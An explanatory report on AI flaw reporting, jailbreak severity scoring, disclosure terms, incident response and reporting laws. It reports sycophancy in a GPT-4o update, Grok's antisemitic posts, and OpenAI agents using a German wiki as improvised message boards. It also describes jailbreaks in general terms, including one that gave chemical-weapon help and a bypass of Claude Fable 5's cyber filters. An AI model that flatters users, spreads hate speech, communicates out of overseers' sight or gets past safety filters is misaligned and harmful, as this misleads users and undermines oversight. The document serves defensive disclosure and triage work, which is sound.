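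A flaw report is a structured account of harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI system, whether or not the behaviour is a vulnerability. Because the term is broad, an outsider such as a pharmacist can describe what a chatbot did without first working out whether it was a security flaw, a content violation or an ordinary mistake.

### What staff need from a report

A report like this one would let staff start work at once. If the pharmacist wrote only that the chatbot "gives dangerous advice about painkillers", they would have almost no information to act on.

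| Detail | The pharmacist's report | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Product and time | Chatbot in the insurer's phone app, 3 November, 21:40 | The model or its instructions may have changed since |
| Conversation number | Copied from the app | Staff can find the exact exchange in the logs |
| Full conversation | Fourteen messages about back pain, then a question about ibuprofen | The answer may depend on earlier messages |
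| What went wrong | The chatbot approved ibuprofen for someone who had mentioned warfarin | Staff can see which rule the reply broke |
| Number of tries | Wrong answer in two of ten | Gives a first estimate of the failure rate |
| Possible victims | Members who take warfarin | Helps staff to rate the damage |
| Harm so far | None known | Anyone already hurt needs help first |
| Publication | Not published | A public attack leaves less time for a fix |

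*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because the law differs between countries, where the user was. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave an open box for the rest. Only two ask whether the flaw is already public, which people who handle reports called critical for deciding what to deal with first.

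### From report to reply

Security teams call the sorting of reports triage. An engineer at the insurer starts by repeating the pharmacist's conversation 40 times on the current version of the chatbot. Six answers approve the ibuprofen, which confirms the fault and suggests a failure rate of about 15 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 30 per cent. If all 40 answers had been safe, the true rate could still have been as high as 7 per cent, so the engineer would have needed to look up the original conversation before closing the report as "not reproducible".

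Staff also need to know how often an attack works within the number of tries an attacker can realistically make. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests plotting successes against the number of requests. It also warns that a plain success rate lumps together how far the model complied, how bad the content was, what resources the attack took and how much the result depended on the settings. Two jailbreaks that each work half the time differ greatly in severity if one produces crude insults and the other produces working malware.

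Staff then write down who could be hurt. In the pharmacist's report, that is the user. In a report about sextortion scripts, it is someone outside the conversation, who may need protection from the user. After rating the damage, the duty officer sends the report to the team responsible for fixing the problem. The report about the wrong ibuprofen answer goes to the insurer's model team, with a copy to the developer if the fault also appears without the insurer's instructions. The pharmacist should get an acknowledgement, a decision with reasons, and a date for the next update.

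Developers often don't reply to outside reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe an email that Barton-Cooper sent in October 2025 to xAI's address for model safety problems. It reported a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response. The pair also tried the feedback function in Google's product, which let them mark a reply as unsafe but not explain the method or track the report. A button like this is adequate for reporting one bad answer, since Google can look up the conversation, but it's a poor way to report a technique that works on many questions.

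### One form for many companies

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed adapting software vulnerability disclosure to general-purpose AI. People who find flaws would submit a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish research done in good faith. A shared system would then pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

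FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, is an attempt to build that shared system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that existing forms varied widely in length.

| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
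| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Eight had some process for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The forms were last checked between July 2025 and January 2026, so the survey did not cover OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty.

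The experts disagreed about how much the form should ask. Finders wanted it short, while the people who receive reports wanted it thorough. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six answers and shows further questions only when they are relevant. It first asks whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

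The pharmacist would answer no to all three questions, and the form would produce a hazard report. If someone else found a planted web page that made the chatbot give the same answer, the form would produce a vulnerability report, because an attacker could use the page. Neither person would need to know how security professionals define these terms.

The finder can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or choose who should receive it. Recipients can include developers, incident databases and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes among software makers since 1988. FLARE-AI can convert a report into CERT/CC's format. When the tool appeared on 1 July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

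Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely, because an unfixed jailbreak could be stolen from any organisation that holds it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Under their design, developers receive the technical details, while incident databases receive only what is fit for the public. It would still be sensible to tell CERT/CC and the affected developers about a dangerous technique before anyone else.

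### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Even a report that reaches the right people can cause trouble if they disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity filters of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, days after the model's launch, the US government put it under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic suspended access. The controls ended on 30 June, and the model returned to users worldwide.

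Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. On this view, an attacker gained nothing from the jailbreak, while companies that wanted to check their own code with Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days.

The government's concern was still reasonable. Fable 5 was capable of hacking, so its filters were an important part of the case for offering it to the public. The report of a bypass came from a large technology company with capable security staff. Officials could lift a suspension within days, but if they waited and the report proved serious, they could not undo any attacks that followed. They also had little independent evidence, and the company that called the problem minor was losing sales while the model was unavailable.

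The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular flaws gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show what else the technique could unlock, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task and fail on a hard one. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned, which shows that a developer can counter a particular jailbreak within weeks, though with more false alarms. The classifier's 99 per cent success rate was for a technique Anthropic already knew, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier would work against the next one.

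Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes wider effects of the suspension, including arguments about open-source models and whether countries should depend on AI from abroad. Customers outside the United States had learned that a disagreement between an American company and its government could remove a product overnight. A shared severity scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it could have helped the company and the officials argue about the same questions.

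### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing new | Work at the level of a security expert |
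| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models a working attack needs | Long expert work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

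Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or famous it is.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. They might also raise it for a technique that exposes a new, critical flaw in software used all over the world. Such a technique would get no points for breadth, because it works on only one vulnerability.

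The floor keeps a company from lowering a rating after seeing the total. It protects less than it appears to, because the company's staff usually also choose the four scores, and someone who wanted a lower level could give fewer points for capability gain.

The rating for the same model behavior also depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would give attackers nothing, and the level would be zero.

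Comparing a jailbreak with what other tools already allow is a sensible way to measure what it adds, but it can understate the total danger. If five companies' models could all be jailbroken to write the same working attack, each company could point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak low, even though the total danger would be greater than if only one model could do it. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that assessors used for comparison. Officials would also want to know what the jailbreak makes possible, regardless of what other tools can do.

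Because the total is the sum of the axes, a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A public technique that helps attackers slightly can therefore get the same total as a secret one that helps them a great deal. The secret technique should be reassessed as soon as someone publishes it, because its discoverability score would jump.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. Because an industry body backs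 the system, it could make different developers' ratings easier to compare.

### A formula from a bug bounty

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for AI systems, takes a different approach. It pays outsiders for jailbreaks of many companies' models and needs to rank a large number of them quickly. 0DIN's *JEF framework expansion giving back to the AI safety community* puts the volume at hundreds of submissions a month. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

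score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1. BV is the "blast radius" across vendors, or how many companies' products the technique works on, and BM is the same for individual models. RT, or retargetability, is how many different forbidden subjects the technique works on. FD is output fidelity, or how fully the replies supply what the attacker asked for.

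Suppose a jailbreak scores 0.6 for vendors, 0.5 for models, 0.4 for retargetability and 0.8 for fidelity. The weighted values are 0.15, 0.075, 0.12 and 0.24, which add up to 0.585. Multiplying by 10 gives a score of 5.85. If the finder showed that the jailbreak worked on every subject, retargetability would rise to 1 and the score to 7.65.

0DIN measures fidelity by running replies through standard tests that look for the components of a useful answer. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a pass mark of 70 per cent, and results below that don't qualify for a bounty. Finders can run the tests themselves before submitting to check their likely score, which is much more transparent than having a company apply a private standard.

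0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain. A technique that made every model recite a public library book could score close to 10 if the book's subjects were on the forbidden list, but it would be CJS-0 on a scale like Anthropic's. However, judging capability gain takes an expert who knows what attackers can already do, and experts may disagree. Anyone who runs 0DIN's tests and counts the affected models should get about the same score.

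### Harms that give nobody a new capability

Anthropic wrote its scale for cyberattacks, where it makes sense to ask what new abilities an attacker gains. That question makes much less sense for self-harm or hate speech, because anyone can write a racist insult without a model, and a suicidal person doesn't need expert help to be in danger. A company that extended the CJS rules to these subjects would rate most reports about them zero.

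0DIN's formula can also rank reports in a strange order. Suppose one report describes a technique that makes every model write insults on any subject. It scores 1 on every variable, which gives 10 overall. In another, the insurer's chatbot, and no other, encourages a suicidal member to act after a long conversation. That report scores 0.2 for vendors, 0.1 for models, 0 for retargetability and 1 for fidelity, which gives 3.65. 0DIN designed the formula to rank jailbreak techniques, and the second report doesn't involve one, so the low score would be the insurer's mistake for using the formula there.

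*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers a better starting point. It rates replies on two scales, "legitimization" and "enablement", which roughly separate making a harm seem acceptable from helping someone carry it out. A reply that calls an ethnic group vermin may legitimise a great deal without enabling anything in particular, whereas a dry list of steps for an attack enables harm but does little to legitimise it. For a person in crisis, a reply that approves of suicide can be dangerous even if it gives no information about methods.

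Neither scale measures how many people a flaw will reach, which matters a great deal for hate speech. One insult shown to the person who asked for it does little damage, but a method used to post 100,000 insults on a town's social media pages in the week of an attack on a mosque could do a lot. Academic researchers who advised on FLARE-AI similarly wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society.

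*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, published by the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that AI safety needs an approach specific to each customer. This seems right for the insurer. It could rate a content report by how badly the reply could injure someone, whether the injury would be permanent, how many members are likely to see a similar reply, and whether those members are especially vulnerable. The wrong ibuprofen answer would then get a high rating, even though it gives nobody a new capability and involves no jailbreak.

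The insurer should record these judgements separately before combining them into one grade. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes the same recommendation for jailbreaks, because a combined figure can hide what produced it. A "medium" grade could mean mild harm to thousands of people or a small chance of killing one person, and different people would need to handle each.

### Why severity doesn't settle what to fix first

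Software companies have learned that the most severe flaws are often not the most urgent. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which maintains the CVSS severity scale, checked about 139,000 published flaws in October 2023. Its data showed that attackers exploited about 3,900 of them over the next 30 days. A company that fixed every flaw rated 7 or higher would have fixed 57 per cent of the list, and only about 4 per cent of those fixes would have been for flaws that attackers exploited.

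Security teams therefore use other tools alongside CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In the same comparison, a company that fixed only flaws with at least a 10 per cent chance would have fixed under 3 per cent of the list, and about 65 per cent of the flaws it fixed would have been ones that attackers exploited. But it would have fixed only 63 per cent of all exploited flaws, compared with 82 per cent for the company that went by severity. Teams using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) answer a series of questions about exploitation and consequences to decide, for example, whether to act now or keep watching.

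Nobody has the data for a public EPSS for jailbreaks, because there is no shared record of which ones people use. But a developer that hosts its own model can search its logs for a reported technique and count the accounts that used it, except where a customer has paid for deletion. Traditional software makers often can't do this because they can't see what happens on their customers' computers. Suppose a developer has these three reports on the same morning.

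| Report | Severity | Current use | Time to a first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that gives expert-level help with hacking | High | None in the logs; known only to the finder | Two months |
| Jailbreak that helps beginners with old attacks | Medium | Public; 400 accounts yesterday | One day |
| Wrong answer about warfarin | High for patients; no jailbreak rating | About four users a month | One hour |

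It makes sense to correct the warfarin answer that morning and block the public jailbreak the next day, while a specialist starts on the expert-level jailbreak and sets an alert for anyone else who tries it. If the alert goes off, that report moves to the front of the queue. A team that worked strictly by jailbreak severity might spend two months on the expert-level jailbreak while hundreds of accounts a day used the public one, and it might never address the risk to patients.

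### Non-disclosure terms and the developers' case for secrecy

People who report flaws usually want to be able to talk about them eventually. But OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement in their private bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Anyone who isn't accepted or won't sign has no comparable way to report such a jailbreak.

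Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a finder publishes a working jailbreak before the fix, anyone can use it. The model's replies may contain instructions that remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model. A small variation may still get past the new filter, and the original technique may work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. A private programme also lets the developer check who the participants are before paying them to attack a safeguard against weapons.

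Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that harmful replies and full prompts should stay confidential, but they object to confidentiality terms that have no time limit and cover even a general description of the problem. Under traditional coordinated disclosure, secrecy lasted only a few months, and finders could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign away that freedom "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

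The reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to prompts and instructions than to basic facts. A finder would not help an attacker much by announcing that a jailbreak existed, was severe and took seven weeks to fix. Anthropic has published how many serious vulnerabilities its paid testers found in different versions of its filters. If a company can release such figures about its own product, it is hard to see why an outsider should have to stay silent about similar facts forever.

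Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has very different terms. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention. The subject may also matter, since a software maker can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's broader point holds, because the cyber programme shows that a developer can accept reports of serious jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence.

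Some companies may prefer not to receive reports at all. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence in court. But ignoring a report is a weak defence in practice, because the finder still has the dated email, and a court might take a poor view of a company that ignored detailed evidence of weapons instructions.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

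Developers mostly grade reports themselves, often by rules that finders can't see. They have an incentive to give low grades, because they like to announce that outside testers failed to break their models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and reports that even with this access, the companies dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to fix them. Finders have an incentive to seek high grades, which can bring money and attention, and both writers work with people who look for jailbreaks. An outside referee would therefore help both developers and finders.

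Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to an independent assessor. If a company's managers overruled the assessor, they would have to sign the decision, and the company would count it in published statistics. But a very detailed rule for weapons questions would in effect describe a useful answer. A company could publish the general criteria and the pass mark, as 0DIN does, and show the rest to vetted assessors.

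In the longer term, they propose a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a fixed period for repairs, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. In the Fable 5 case, such a body could have tested the Amazon technique and given officials an opinion from someone other than Anthropic.

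The design has weaknesses. If developers pay for the clearing house, they may gain influence over its grades. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be very attractive to thieves and hostile governments. And a fixed deadline suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. Google argues that fixing content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples. The Fable 5 classifier supports their claim for a single known technique, but it also caused extra false alarms, which take longer to fix.

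Developers already have one channel for warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks and poisoned data), threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This channel can work quickly because the companies don't have to publish anything, but outsiders can't easily judge how much the members share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to release figures on its use. A deployer such as the insurer would still depend on its developer to pass on a warning. The channel matters most for findings from the private bounties, because the bounty terms leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second company directly.

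## Responding to an incident when there is no patch

By the time the insurer's engineer confirms the pharmacist's report, the chatbot may already be giving the same dangerous answer to other members. Security teams routinely handle incidents by detecting the problem, containing it, removing the cause, recovering, and reviewing what happened. The same steps suit harmful output, but the work at each step is different.

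| Step | An intruder with a stolen password | A chatbot that approves a dangerous drug combination |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert about an unusual login | A complaint, or more violations than usual in a sample of replies |
| Contain | Lock the account and disconnect affected computers | Stop answering questions about medicines |
| Remove the cause | Delete the intruder's software and patch the weakness | Undo the change that led to the answers, if anyone can identify it |
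| Recover | Restore the systems from clean backups | Test the chatbot, switch the feature back on and warn members who got bad advice |
| Review | Find out how the intruder got in | Find out why the tests and filters missed the answers |

Removing the cause is the hardest step of conventional incident response to apply to a model. After patching a server, an engineer can repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. If a model's fault comes from its training, the insurer may never remove it, and a temporary measure may stay in place for months. Recovery involves restoring the service and also helping any member who took the pill before the chatbot was corrected.

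### Ways to contain harmful output

The table lists the main choices, roughly from fastest to slowest. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives the model before each conversation.

| Action | Rough time | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | Minutes | Everyone loses it, including people who were getting good answers |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Unrelated replies may change, and the model may not always follow the new instruction |
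| Add a filter rule | Hours | Blocks some harmless messages and misses unexpected wording |
| Return to an earlier model | Hours to days | Brings back faults that the newer model had fixed |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Can introduce new faults, so the company has to repeat its tests |

Switching off a feature is the surest way to stop the harm, but it can disrupt users. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 left its users without the model for 18 days. A partial shutdown disrupts them less but can leave gaps. For example, X restricted Grok's image editing in replies, but the separate Grok app stayed available. The insurer could switch off only its answers about medicines and show the number of a pharmacist's helpline instead. The person on duty overnight needs the authority to do this without a manager's approval.

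A new line in the system prompt can tell an insurer's chatbot never to approve ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. The change takes effect with the next message, but it might also make the chatbot refuse questions about safer painkillers. The insurer should therefore rerun at least part of its pre-launch test before relying on it. A filter rule can back up the prompt, though a rule that matches "ibuprofen" will miss brand names such as Advil and Nurofen unless someone adds them.

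An insurer that uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it, and can return to an earlier version only if the developer still offers that version. The insurer might therefore immediately turn off answers about medicines, test a new prompt and filter that afternoon, and restore the feature while the developer works on the model.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI used several of these measures in April 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

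The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for replies users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released it anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, who played no part in this problem. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding the flattery, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

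MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that people complained widely about ChatGPT's replies and mocked them on social media. OpenAI monitored feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, between 72 and 96 hours after the update's release began, it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday, it started returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back before paying subscribers.

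OpenAI made its first correction on the day it decided one was necessary, so most of the delay came from recognising the problem. Its review therefore focused on noticing such faults earlier. OpenAI decided that hallucination, deception and personality problems could block a launch even if the numerical results looked good. It began adding tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The programmer Willison (2025) had found the company's initial explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

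### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's failure in July 2025 was more public because the chatbot posts its replies on X, where it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. xAI had changed some of the code around Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The company said this change accidentally restored outdated instructions, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the update made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones.

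The faulty code ran for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler in public, before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies on X. People could still use it privately. In a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's users with helping it identify the problem quickly. xAI removed posts and added a check to block hate speech before Grok published anything. Sixteen hours was still a long time, given that xAI had promised two months earlier to monitor Grok constantly, after an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide".

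Afterwards, xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. But the code may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, also said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders notice changes like the one Czopek describes, but it doesn't reveal instructions that other code adds later.

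### Agents on a German wiki

The closest parallel from 2026 involved posts by OpenAI's agents rather than replies to ordinary users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 of these posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

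OpenAI had not told the public about the episode. The researchers reconstructed it from the wiki's edit history, which preserved deleted pages. Private chatbot conversations have no such history, so outsiders could not have done the same if the agents had been giving patients bad advice. Within two weeks, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, and disclosed six more reports of such behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

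### Keeping records and finding the cause

A company can investigate a private failure only if it recorded the right information beforehand. For each reply, the insurer should log the time, the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters' scores and decisions, the documents the chatbot looked up, and any setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

The model version matters because companies often release updates gradually. During the GPT-4o release, two people who asked the same question on the same afternoon could have been using different models. The log should contain the full prompt the model received, because other code can add to the prompt that staff wrote, as happened at xAI. It should also include a copy of each document the chatbot consulted, because an attacker whose web page misled the chatbot may take the page down before anyone investigates.

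Records of model versions and standing prompts contain no personal information, so the insurer can keep them for years. It may have to delete the conversations much sooner, so it should copy the relevant ones to a secure file as soon as it suspects an incident.

Even complete records may not prove what caused a bad reply, because the model's output varies. Suppose the insurer suspects a new system prompt. An engineer asks the warfarin question 40 times with the old prompt and gets one dangerous answer, then 40 times with the new prompt and gets four. This is weak evidence against the new prompt, because if the two prompts were equally bad, the new one would still produce at least four of the five dangerous answers about 18 per cent of the time. With 400 attempts each, a result of ten dangerous answers from the old prompt and 40 from the new would almost never occur by chance.

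The cause is harder to find when several changes are made at once. If the insurer changed its prompt, its drug reference and its filter on the same day, there are eight combinations of old and new to test. Testing each 400 times takes 3,200 replies, which is feasible. OpenAI had combined its changes during training, so it would have had to train a separate model to test each combination. Releasing changes one at a time where possible is therefore safer, though it slows down improvements.

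The cause of a bad reply in an individual conversation may remain unknown. If 0.5 per cent of replies were bad before an update and 2 per cent were bad afterwards, the update probably caused about three-quarters of the later bad replies, but nobody can tell which ones. A patient who sues over a particular answer may therefore struggle to prove that the update caused it.

### How many people to tell

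Suppose a national pharmacy chain releases a faulty update to its chatbot. The update runs for six hours, and 2 per cent of the 40,000 conversations in that time contain a dangerous reply. About 800 people may therefore need a warning, or slightly fewer if some had more than one of these conversations. If the usual rate is 0.5 per cent, about 200 of the 800 conversations would have gone wrong without the update, but the people in them need a warning just as much.

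In practice, the company has to estimate the 2 per cent figure from a random sample.

| Conversations read | Dangerous replies found | Estimated total | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 220 to 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 800 | 490 to 1,230 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 800 | 650 to 970 |

A sample of 200 is enough to show that the company has a serious problem, but not how many people to prepare for.

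Even with a good estimate of the total, the company still wouldn't know whom to warn. It could run an automated grader over all 40,000 conversations. With the 75 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision from the insurer's earlier test, the grader would flag 1,000 conversations. Staff reviewing those would find 600 of the dangerous replies, but the 200 people who received the others would get no warning.

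The company could instead warn all 40,000 users, but most of them had asked about opening hours or deliveries, and a vague warning might lead some to stop taking a medicine they need. If the fault affected only conversations that mentioned at least two medicines, and the logs show 5,000 of these, the company could message those users at once and ask them to check the advice with a pharmacist. The 5,000 would include all 800 affected users, along with 4,200 who didn't need the message. Staff could then read the 5,000 conversations, which would take ten people about a day at a minute each, and telephone the users in the most danger. The company would still be unable to contact users who gave no contact details.

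### What companies must report to the authorities

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting AI incidents, but most of the failures described here fall outside them.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
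| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | In practice from 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover an insurer that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. They define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The definition covers death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm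 from a "catastrophic risk". It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Grok's posts don't fit this definition. The flattering version of GPT-4o wouldn't have fit it either, even if it had led 60 people to stop taking essential medicines and die, because flattery isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. A lawyer might call that a loss of control, a term that neither law defines, but OpenAI could still change the model's instructions and withdraw it.

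Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A chatbot telling patients to combine ibuprofen and warfarin would not trigger this duty. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, but it covers the same narrow class of events. A large developer that fails to report such an event in New York can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The state has opened registration for developers and announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

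The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader. It covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death or serious harm to their health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The wrong advice about ibuprofen could qualify if a patient bled badly. Grok's posts might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but flattery would count only if it led to one of these harms. Both 2025 incidents happened before the duty for general-purpose models began.

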